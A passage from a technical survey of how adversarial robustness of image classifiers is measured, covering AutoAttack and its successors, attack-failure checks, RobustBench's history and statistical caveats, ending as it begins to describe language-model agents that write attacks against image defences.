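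On 10 of 24 defences, the search lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did, even though Yao and colleagues had added BPDA to AutoAttack to make the comparison fair. The largest difference was on a model by Stutz and colleagues that rejects suspicious inputs. Its robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under the search with three attacks, and 26.87% with eight. The designers' own adaptive attack had lowered it to 36.9%, or 31.6% when combined with black-box attacks, so the search beat their results only with eight attacks.

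The search did worse than experts' hand-made attacks on some other defenses. It left a detector by Hu and colleagues with 3.07% robust accuracy, while a hand-made attack reduced it to zero. On one k-winners-take-all model, it left 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for a hand-made attack, after Yao and colleagues had removed the attack already known to work. Results also depended on the time allowed. Another k-winners-take-all model, which was adversarially trained, kept 63.56% under the usual limit but only 17.70% when each attack had 30 seconds per image. The longer run took 38 hours, in addition to 26 hours of searching.

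On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the search gained almost nothing over AutoAttack, with results ranging from 0.08 points better to 0.02 points worse. The attacks it found ran 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack, but finding and running them took longer in total on all five models. Yao and colleagues point out that these defences change only how a model is trained, so there is no special mechanism for an adaptive attack to get around.

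*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes a different tool with nearly the same name, which adapts its starting points to the model under attack. An older method, ODI, gives every class a random weight and first changes the image to raise the weighted sum of the logits. On 11 defences, the weights that led to successful attacks were skewed in different directions for different models. For some models, even starting by raising the correct class's score helped, perhaps because of gradient masking. The 2022 tool records which weights worked in the first round and draws similar ones later.

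The method also stops attacking difficult images. Before each restart, it sorts the images by loss, drops a growing share of those with the lowest loss, and gives the rest more steps. This is a sensible way to use a fixed budget of steps, although every dropped image counts as correctly classified. The method won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams.

### AutoAE and MALT

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) replaced the elaborate searches with a greedy rule called AutoAE. In each round, AutoAE adds the attack and number of iterations that break the most additional pictures per iteration. For example, if attack A breaks 320 pictures in 32 iterations and attack B breaks 500 in 100, AutoAE adds A first because it breaks 10 per iteration and B breaks only 5. If A has already broken 300 of the pictures that B can break, B adds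 only 2 per iteration. AutoAE would then add a third attack that breaks 90 new pictures in 30 iterations, or 3 per iteration, before B.

Adding an attack to an ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller part of that ensemble. Liu and colleagues used this to prove that AutoAE breaks at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the images that the best ensemble from the same pool could break with the same number of iterations. The guarantee holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble. It is also loose compared with the differences between rival ensembles, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

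The practical results were stronger than the guarantee. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for each norm, using models ranked only 49th and 14th on their respective leaderboards, and tested the ensembles on 45 leading defences. AutoAE never did worse than AutoAttack. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget, half the gains were 0.05 points or less and the largest was 0.46. On five ImageNet models, the gains ranged from 0.18 to 1.44 points.

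Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model of the time, using 664 iterations of four standard attacks, and reported that it cut the model's robust accuracy from 66.53% to 46.3%. This result needs confirmation, because AutoAttack and MultiTargeted together had used similar methods and far more computation but left robust accuracy at 66.56%. RobustBench still listed 66.56% as the best known figure in April 2026.

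*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) changes only the choice of target classes. MALT targets the nine wrong classes whose decision boundaries seem nearest, instead of the nine with the highest scores. It estimates the distance to each boundary much as FAB does, by dividing the predicted class's lead over the other class by how quickly that lead can shrink. FAB repeats the estimate at every step, but MALT makes it once, on the original image, for the 100 highest-scoring classes. It then runs APGD with the DLR loss against the nearest nine. For two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack had failed, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

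Making the estimate once is enough if the gradients change little between the original image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for simple two-layer networks. On real models, they found that the logits roughly followed a linear prediction, though less closely for images that were hard to attack.

MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, plus a few more. Robust accuracy was at most 0.07 points lower than under AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 models and 0.02 to 0.06 points lower on five ImageNet models, where one image is 0.02 points. An image that withstands the whole attack takes about 1,900 passes through the network, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. Most of the saving comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong classes, MALT could change only the order of the targets.

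The table compares the methods on adversarially trained models, except that the tests of the 2022 tool covered a wider mix of defences.

| Method | How it chooses | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Adversarial Attacks | genetic search for a chain of attacks | 0.07 to 0.10 points lower on four CIFAR-10 models | a sixth of the gradient computations, after three days of searching |
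| Adaptive AutoAttack (2021) | search over attacks, losses and network changes | from 0.08 points lower to 0.02 higher on five CIFAR-10 models | 1.6 to 3.6 times faster, after 9 to 13 hours of searching |
| Adaptive Auto Attack (2022) | learned starting directions, hard pictures dropped | lower on all of nearly 50 models | about a tenth of the iterations |
| AutoAE | most new errors per iteration | 0.01 to 0.46 points lower on 20 CIFAR-10 models | at most 1,000 iterations, after a search about half as long as for the composite attacks |
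| MALT | nearest target classes | 0 to 0.07 points lower on four CIFAR-100 models | 3.4 to 3.9 times faster |

### Why AutoAttack stayed the standard

In 2022 AutoAE arguably met the condition that RobustBench's founders had set for replacing AutoAttack, but the leaderboard did not switch. Its "best known" column also omits some lower published scores. For the model by Carmon and colleagues, both the composite attacks and AutoAE reduced its accuracy to 59.38%, but in April 2026 the column still listed AutoAttack's 59.53%.

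RobustBench probably kept AutoAttack for practical reasons. Switching would mean either retesting about a hundred models, at several hours each, or mixing scores from two different tests. Most scores would fall by only a few hundredths of a point, which would change the order only of models with nearly equal scores. Yao and colleagues found large gains mostly on detectors, randomised models and models with non-differentiable parts, none of which RobustBench admits.

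The successors also lack some of AutoAttack's advantages. Building a separate attack for each defence brings back the unequal effort that a fixed test was meant to remove. Liu and colleagues add that users of the composite attacks have to choose the chain's length and how to balance strength against computation. AutoAE and MALT avoid these problems but don't use Square Attack. If RobustBench replaced AutoAttack with either of them, it would lose its only attack that needs no gradients, along with the automatic warning about unreliable scores that depends on that attack.

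### Checking whether an attack worked

High accuracy under every attack can mean either that the model is robust or that the attacks failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, proposes checks on the attack's run to detect such failures. It separates failures caused by the model's loss surface, such as obfuscated gradients, from failures of the attack's optimisation.

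One of the optimisation failures is a programming fault in which the attack returns only its last picture, even if an earlier one fooled the model. For example, PGD may fool the model at step 12, but by step 20 the picture has drifted back to the correct side of the boundary. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Their indicator is 1 when the last picture is not adversarial but an earlier one was, and the fix is to save the earlier one.

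In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed testing an attack on a modified version of the defended model, in which every picture is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the original model is no evidence of robustness. Finding them is less informative, because the original model's adversarial examples may be harder to find. The 2019 guidelines had already suggested trying a new attack on a defence known to be broken, but this test is more specific because it uses the defence in question.

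### AttackBench and differences between libraries

AttackBench ranks attacks instead of defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes through the network. It counts the passes itself and keeps the best altered picture from the whole run, which avoids the fault described above.

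Comparing attacks at one perturbation budget can mislead, because one may be stronger at small budgets and another at large ones. AttackBench therefore uses the whole *robustness curve*, which gives robust accuracy for every budget. If *d*ᵢ is the size of the smallest harmful change that an attack found for picture *i*, the curve is

$$
\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i>\varepsilon].
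$$

The example below has four pictures, all classified correctly without an attack, with sizes in brightness steps.

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 7.25 |
| Attack B | 6 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 7.75 |
| Smaller of the two | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 6.75 |

With a budget of 4, attack A leaves 75% accuracy and attack B leaves 100%. With a budget of 8.5, A leaves 50% and B leaves 25%. Comparing the attacks at only one of these budgets would give the wrong impression of which is stronger at the other.

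The last row describes the best result from the whole pool of attacks. AttackBench measures how close each attack comes to it. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero, *S*_a the area under attack *a*'s curve up to ε₀, and *S*_pool the area under the pool's curve. The attack's optimality is

$$
\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-S_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-S_{\text{pool}}}.
$$

In the example, ε₀ is 12 and each area equals the average in the last column. Attack A's optimality is (12 − 7.25)/(12 − 6.75), or 90.5%, and attack B's is 81.0%. Running both and keeping the smaller change gives 100%.

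The same attack can score very differently depending on which library implements it. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found implementations that crash or handle class labels wrongly. Two papers can therefore both report "accuracy under APGD" after running attacks of very different strength, so readers need to know the library and the settings to interpret either figure. RobustBench largely avoids this problem by running one version of AutoAttack on every entry.

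### Attack frontiers and query budgets

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used the optimality measure to build ensembles and rank defences. Guidelines had long recommended reporting the whole curve, but leaderboards still showed only one point on it. Scionis and colleagues call the pool's best curve for a model the *attack frontier*, and try to get as close to it as possible with a limited number of queries, each of which is one forward or backward pass through the model.

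Their pool contains seven minimum-norm methods, which produce the whole curve in one run. The methods cover the ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms, the last of which counts how many values have changed. APGD works within a fixed budget, so Scionis and colleagues wrote a variant that shrinks the budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries. The pool also includes runs from five random starting points and runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes.

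A greedy rule then divides the queries among the attacks. Like AutoAE, it repeatedly makes the addition with the greatest benefit per unit of computation. It measures benefit as the gain in average optimality over 17 models and all perturbation budgets, whereas AutoAE counts errors on one model at one budget. The rule produced ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for each norm. Each contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue later without repeating work. In the largest ℓ∞ ensemble, 8,700 of the 12,000 queries went to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs, whereas AutoAttack relies heavily on targeted runs.

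The test used 13 other models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Average optimality on these models was within 0.4 points of the average on the 17 models used to build the ensembles, so the rule had not overfitted much. The next table compares the largest ensembles with AutoAttack, which can also test ℓ1 budgets but not ℓ0.

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble did at least as well over the whole curve | Models on which it did at least as well at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
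|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The comparison over the whole curve slightly favours the ensembles, because the greedy rule was designed to do well on it. AutoAttack also had to run separately at ten budgets, and Scionis and colleagues drew straight lines between the results. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, which RobustBench uses for its main ranking, AutoAttack remained the stronger test. Four of the ensemble's five successes were ties, and AutoAttack averaged at most 6,691 queries per image, compared with 12,000 for the ensemble.

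The ℓ2 results include a gain of 4.8 points on one ImageNet model, but none of the 13 models had been trained for an ℓ2 budget. Four of the 17 models used to build the ensembles had been, and the largest ensemble matched AutoAttack on three of them and was 0.1 points weaker on the fourth. AutoAttack seems to miss more when a model is attacked under a norm it was not trained for, so the ℓ2 gains are weak evidence about the scores of models trained for ℓ2.

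### Ranking defences by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the models at each one to measure how much the ranking of defences depends on the budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

They introduced the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to get a single ranking without choosing a budget. For each picture, they take the largest change that any model in the pool required, and these values form a curve called the *defence frontier*. A model's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier. Suppose fooling model X takes changes of 4 and 10 on two pictures, and fooling model Y takes 8 and 7. The frontier values are 8 and 10, which average 9. Model X averages 7, so its DOI is about 78%, and model Y averages 7.5, so its DOI is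 about 83%.

The index sometimes reverses the ranking by accuracy at the standard budget. Under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ budget, a CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues had 66.5% accuracy and one by Cui and colleagues had 67.8%. The Gowal model still had the higher DOI, 87.7% against 83.8%, because it did better at other budgets. The accuracy gap was larger in an ℓ2 case, where a model by Wang and colleagues had 71.1% at the standard budget and one by Maini and colleagues had 58.9%, but the Wang model's DOI was slightly lower, at 59.5% against 60.4%.

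Ranks also differ between norms. Gowal and colleagues' model came first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained for ℓ1 came first under that norm and third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞.

The DOI avoids a reference budget, but it still makes a choice about budgets by weighting them all equally up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero. This range can include changes too large for any plausible threat model, and a model can gain rank by resisting them. For someone who knows which changes matter, the curve at those budgets is more useful than the index. The index also depends on the pool of models, since adding one very robust model can lower the DOI of all the others. Scionis and colleagues fixed and released their pool so that new defences are compared against the same models.

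They also suggest using the smallest ensemble to reject weak defences early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower the new one further. They treat this comparison as conclusive. It does show that the full ensemble would place the new model's curve below the older one's, but the older curve is itself an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the new one.

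The attack frontier has the same limitation. It shows the best result from known attacks, and how far that is from the true worst case is unknown. If every attack in the pool fails on a defence in the same way, they will all appear close to optimal. This is a real possibility here, because all seven methods follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their test is unreliable for defences that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. For the record-holding MeanSparse model, a pool without BPDA might have produced a frontier about two points too high at the standard budget. More queries would bring an ensemble closer to the frontier, but only a new kind of attack could lower it.

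## 2018 to 2026: what the leaderboard's numbers can and cannot compare

Newer attacks have lowered AutoAttack's scores on ordinary adversarially trained models by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so a gap of several points between two such models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard is probably real. Readers cannot tell from the scores what caused the gap, because the models also differ in their training images, their size and how much accuracy they give up on unmodified images.

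### The record since 2018

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rose by almost 30 points in six years. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that ranked first in April 2026. The table lists the main steps and the best known robust accuracy RobustBench gave for each at that date.

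| Year | Model | Network | Added training pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 66.56% |
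| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network. The first number in its name is the number of layers and the second is its width relative to a basic design. Synthetic pictures come from an image generator.

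This history is a reconstruction. Somebody who trusted the published figures in late 2019 would have put Zhang and Xu's overrated model first.

The board's record may no longer be the best result. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), reports a higher score, 74.97% under AutoAttack, for a vision transformer that was not on the board in April 2026. (Another table in the paper has 74.94%, a difference of three pictures.) A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate.

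### Method, data and size

Some leaderboard entries differ in little besides the training method. For a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images, robust accuracy rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 53.08% with TRADES, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. Better methods therefore added about 14 points, most of them by 2020. Among networks of any size trained without extra images, the best score rose from 57.14% in October 2020 to 58.09% in April 2026, while the overall record rose by almost eight points.

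The clearest measure of what extra real images add is Gowal and colleagues' 2020 comparison of the same WideResNet-70-16 trained with and without them. The scores were 65.87% with the extra images and 57.14% without, a difference of 8.7 points.

Synthetic images later did even better. Training a WideResNet-70-16 with one million of them gave 64.20% robust accuracy in early 2021, and 100 million gave 66.10% later that year. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% with only 50 million images from a better generator. According to Wu and colleagues, the last two models used the same batch size and training length, so image quality probably explains much of the 4.6-point gain.

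In a more controlled test, Wu and colleagues also trained one transformer design several times, changing only the share of synthetic pictures. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.85% with only real CIFAR-10 pictures to 73.77% when nine tenths were synthetic, and ordinary accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. The effect may be smaller for WideResNets, since transformers usually need more data.

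RobustBench marks 26 of the 98 defended models as using extra data, but another 22 trained on between one million and 300 million synthetic images without getting the mark. The record model is one of those 22. Filtering the leaderboard for models without extra data therefore still leaves models trained on very different numbers of images.

Enlarging a network helps more when it trains on extra images. With 100 million synthetic images, Gowal and colleagues' 2021 models scored 58.50% with a small 18-layer network, 63.38% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with a WideResNet-70-16. Without added images, Jia and colleagues gained only 1.35 points by moving from a WideResNet-34-10 to a WideResNet-70-16. Because size and data reinforce each other, nobody can neatly separate their contributions to the 30-point rise.

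Comparisons between types of network also depend on the training settings. A transformer with 85 million weights scored 71.31%, against 70.69% for a WideResNet with 267 million, with the same synthetic pictures and training length. But Wu and colleagues had tuned two settings for the transformer. With the values that Wang, Pang and colleagues used, it scored 71.07%, which cut its lead from 0.62 points to 0.38. Wu and colleagues also had to change the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, because the transformer scored only 75.06% even on ordinary pictures with the usual one. The new optimiser added only 0.11 points to a WideResNet-28-10's score, so the optimiser alone does not explain the transformer's lead.

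### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Rows from different papers rarely differ in just one respect. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore varied size, data and picture quality in a single series of experiments. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures, which came from generators of seven different qualities. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match. For pictures of a given quality, they fitted the loss on test pictures with the formula

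$$
L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},
$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the data grow. *E* is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Better pictures lower *E* and also change *B*.

Training took about 7,822 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. One step of ordinary training takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network, but a step of this adversarial training takes the equivalent of about 27 passes, with 20 for the ten PGD steps, one for scoring the original picture, and six for the TRADES loss.

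For a fixed amount of computation *C*, predicted loss is lowest when the number of weights *N* grows as *C* to the power 0.48 and the number of pictures *D* as *C* to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, that means about nine times as many weights and eleven times as many pictures. Adding pictures helps less when their quality is poor. A simpler fit to results from the worst generator gave exponents of 0.73 for *N* and 0.27 for *D*, which favours larger networks.

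By this rule, Wang, Pang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and reached 71.59%, 0.9 points higher. They also used more varied images, some from better generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the rule. Another of their models, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

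The fitted formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024. Training the record model took a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

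This forecast extends far beyond the data, since all the experiments together used a little over 10²² operations. It also assumes WideResNets, and another type of network may follow a different curve. Wu and colleagues' transformer scored 1.26 points higher than the record model after training on as many images, counting repeats, though fewer of them were distinct and their quality was lower. The 90% figure is much less certain than the claim that gaining robustness by scaling up the 2024 recipe takes a very large amount of compute.

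### Altered pictures that also fool people

A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, or some altered pictures might no longer show what their labels say. To find out which, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 each classified the 2,629 test pictures that the record model got wrong under AutoAttack.

The people were right on about 64% of the altered pictures on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. If people classified the other 7,371 altered pictures correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling the formula predicts, but both estimates are rough and the agreement may be partly luck.

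The attack explains only part of the shortfall, because people also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these tiny pictures. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered ones, so the same calculation for the originals gives about 96% or 97%. The attack is therefore responsible for roughly two thirds of the human errors. The 90.46% may also be too high, since the attack targeted the network rather than the people. An attacker who could search for changes that confuse a particular person might cause more errors.

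Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four participants recognised it or one did with high confidence. 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong answer as the model, such as naming another animal for a picture labelled "horse", and the rest showed nothing clear.

This breaks the threat model's assumption that the right answer stays the same. For some pictures, it also supports Fort's defence of errors that people also make. Removing the 727 pictures raises the record model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

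The higher figure would not make a fair ranking by itself. The record model had got every removed picture wrong, so its score could only rise. Another model would have different altered pictures, which people would have to judge separately. Three members of the research team are also too few to settle which pictures count as valid, so the team put some of the pictures in a public quiz.

### How small a gap is meaningful

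Peng and colleagues' 71.07% is 0.38 points above Wang, Pang and colleagues' 70.69%, or 38 pictures out of 10,000. On these particular pictures, the gap is much larger than the variation between repeated runs of AutoAttack. But a researcher usually wants to know which model would do better on new pictures of the same kind, and for that the choice of test pictures matters. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* pictures is

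$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.71\times0.29}{10{,}000}}\approx0.45\text{ points},
$$

so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either way. If somebody had tested the two models on separate sets of 10,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.64 points, and a gap of 0.38 would mean very little.

Both models were tested on the same original pictures, though, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set of pictures lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference. The difference depends only on the pictures where one model withstands the attack and the other does not. If Peng and colleagues' model alone withstands it on *b* pictures and the other model alone on *c*, then *b* − *c* is 38, and the standard error of that difference is about √(*b* + *c*) pictures.

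If the models disagree on 400 pictures, split 219 to 181, the standard error is 20 pictures, or 0.20 points. The 38-picture lead is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If they disagree on 1,000 pictures, split 519 to 481, the standard error is 32 pictures and the same lead is only 1.2 standard errors. The leaderboard lists only totals, not results for each picture, so a reader cannot tell which case applies without rerunning the attack.

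Each row reports the score of one trained model. Training the same design again from another random start would give a slightly different score, so a lead of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence that one method is better than another, even if the difference between the two models is statistically significant.

The budget also varies slightly. Seven entries, including TRADES, use ε = 0.031, or about 7.9 brightness steps instead of 8. The TRADES model's accuracy falls from 84.92% without an attack to 53.08% with one, an average of four points per step. If it fell evenly, adding the missing tenth of a step would lower it by about 0.4 points, enough to put TRADES below Qin and colleagues' 52.84%. This matters little near the top of the board, where every model uses the full budget, but some adjacent entries further down are less than 0.1 points apart. A substantially different budget can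 change the order much more.

### Accuracy given up on ordinary pictures

The board ranks models by robust accuracy alone, but robust models are usually less accurate than undefended ones on unattacked inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 defended models from four of RobustBench's boards. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the defended models and three kinds of undefended model.

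| Board | Defended models | Gap to the best undefended model | Gap to the same or a similar network | Gap to exactly the same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first gap combines the accuracy lost to robustness with the accuracy lost by using an older or smaller network. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in the comparison reaches 99.50%, and few robust models resemble it. The last column isolates the effect of adversarial training better, but it covers only 41, 9, 10 and 30 models. For the rest, Bunzel had to use a related network. For example, the WideResNet-70-16 has no published undefended score, so Bunzel used the 95.34% score of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

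The measured loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training depends on which undefended network is the baseline. Wang, Pang and colleagues' robust WideResNet-28-10 has an ordinary accuracy of 92.44%. That is 3.6 points below the 96.0% given for an undefended network in the original paper on these networks, but 2.3 points below the 94.78% of RobustBench's own undefended copy. The robust model also trained on 20 million synthetic images. If these improved its ordinary accuracy, as they did for the transformer, both gaps understate how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training when the data are equal.

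The cost has fallen among the leaders. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget average 93.65% on ordinary pictures, 5.9 points below the best undefended model. Progress on CIFAR-100 has been slower, and there the top ten are still 21.2 points behind. (Bunzel picks the top ten by AutoAttack score, so MeanSparse comes first on CIFAR-10 despite the stronger attack that put it second.)

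Which model is better depends on how often attacks occur. The record model scores 93.68% on ordinary pictures and 73.71% under attack. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, scores 95.19% and 69.71%. If a share *q* of all pictures came from an attacker as effective as the best known attack, their overall accuracies would be

$$
93.68-19.97\,q\qquad\text{and}\qquad95.19-25.48\,q .
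$$

The two are equal at *q* ≈ 0.27, so MixedNUTS would make fewer mistakes if attackers supplied less than about 27% of the pictures, although it ranks sixth. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If one successful attack would be a disaster, robust accuracy deserves more weight than the share of attacks suggests.

### Shortened tests

Papers that are not on the leaderboard often compare their results with it but do not always run the same test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final layer for robust networks. The layer chooses the class whose typical features are closest to the image's features. Adding it to the record model raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

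The 76.4% came from a weaker test, so it can't be compared directly with the previous record, which is 2.7 points lower. The test used attacks from AutoAttack on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, ran APGD for 40 steps instead of 100, and left out FAB. The paper describes these details in its supplement, while its main table labels the results only "Robust Acc." Wang estimates that the shorter test raises scores by about half a point. The paper's scores for four existing CIFAR-10 models differ from the leaderboard's by amounts ranging from almost nothing to 0.6 points.

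Wang discloses the changes, attributes them to a lack of computing power, and argues that they do not affect comparisons because every model faced the same test. This is only partly right, mainly because a shortened attack can be nearly adequate for an ordinary model but too weak for the new defence, as happened with logit pairing. The smaller sample is a lesser problem. Testing on 2,500 images gives a standard error of about 0.9 points near these scores, twice that of the full set, although comparing models on the same images reduces the error in the difference.

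The new layer raises this concern because it depends partly on all-or-nothing class choices, which obstruct gradients, and on the other images in the batch, so the same image may get different answers in different batches. The layer would probably break RobustBench's rule that a model must be deterministic. Wang recognised the gradient problem and attacked two stand-ins, the original network and a smoother version of the new layer, before running Square Attack on the real model. This test is stronger than a routine AutoAttack run in one respect and weaker in others. For one older model, the reported gain was 5.6 points, which is large for retraining little more than the final layer. An independent, full-length attack would be the natural next step.

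Column labels can mislead even when a paper runs the full AutoAttack test elsewhere. In Wu and colleagues' table on synthetic images, the column headed "AA", their abbreviation for AutoAttack, contains results from 40-step PGD, as the caption explains. The highest entry is 73.77%, but the same design, trained for twice as long, scored about 71% under AutoAttack.

### Small changes and deployed systems

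In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) argued that AutoAttack's changes to images at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors and human observers can spot them almost perfectly. They also argued that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones, where the changes are even easier to detect.

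The first objection is a weaker criticism of the scores than it sounds. AutoAttack is designed only to cause errors, not to avoid detection, so a detector that catches its pictures may still miss those of an attacker who knows about the detector, as Carlini and Wagner showed. The scores also don't measure stealth. An altered picture within the budget proves that the classifier can fail there, whether or not anyone would notice the change.

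But the objection counts against calling a change of 8/255 imperceptible on a 32 × 32 pixel picture. The 727 invalid pictures also support the objection, since some changes within the budget are large enough to alter what people see.

The evidence on image size is mixed. Wu and colleagues point out that transformers led RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard while WideResNets led its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so a designer who relied on CIFAR-10 would have picked the wrong type of network for ImageNet. Their results suggest that the difference was partly due to a shortage of data rather than image size, because transformers also came out ahead on CIFAR-10 once they had enough synthetic images.

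Neither board represents the attackers that a deployed system will face. Those attackers may have no access to the model's gradients, which makes their task harder, but they can change pixels by more than 8/255. Training against small changes also does not guarantee resistance to other kinds of change, such as heavy fog.

In 2020, RobustBench's founders gave several reasons for studying small input changes. Besides security, they listed models that are easier to interpret, adapt better to new tasks, or resist kinds of change they did not see in training. These benefits would be reasons to study robust models even if no real attacker uses an ℓ∞ budget, but each needs its own test, and a higher leaderboard rank does not establish any of them.

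Bartoldson and colleagues warn that images made to fool a highly robust network are more likely to fool people too, so an attacker could use such a network to make misleading images.

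## 2024 to 2026: language models as attackers and as systems under test

Adaptive attacks take experts time to develop, and few RobustBench entries have a recorded attack of this kind. Language models that write and run code might do this work. In an early trial, Carlini's *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), GPT-4 wrote all the code for attacking a newly published image defence, which turned out to be no more robust than an undefended model. Carlini still supplied the instructions, after noticing warning signs in the defence's own evaluation.

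### A benchmark of 75 defences

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent, a language model that can run programs and act on the results, can carry out an entire attack on a defense. Two of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, had argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

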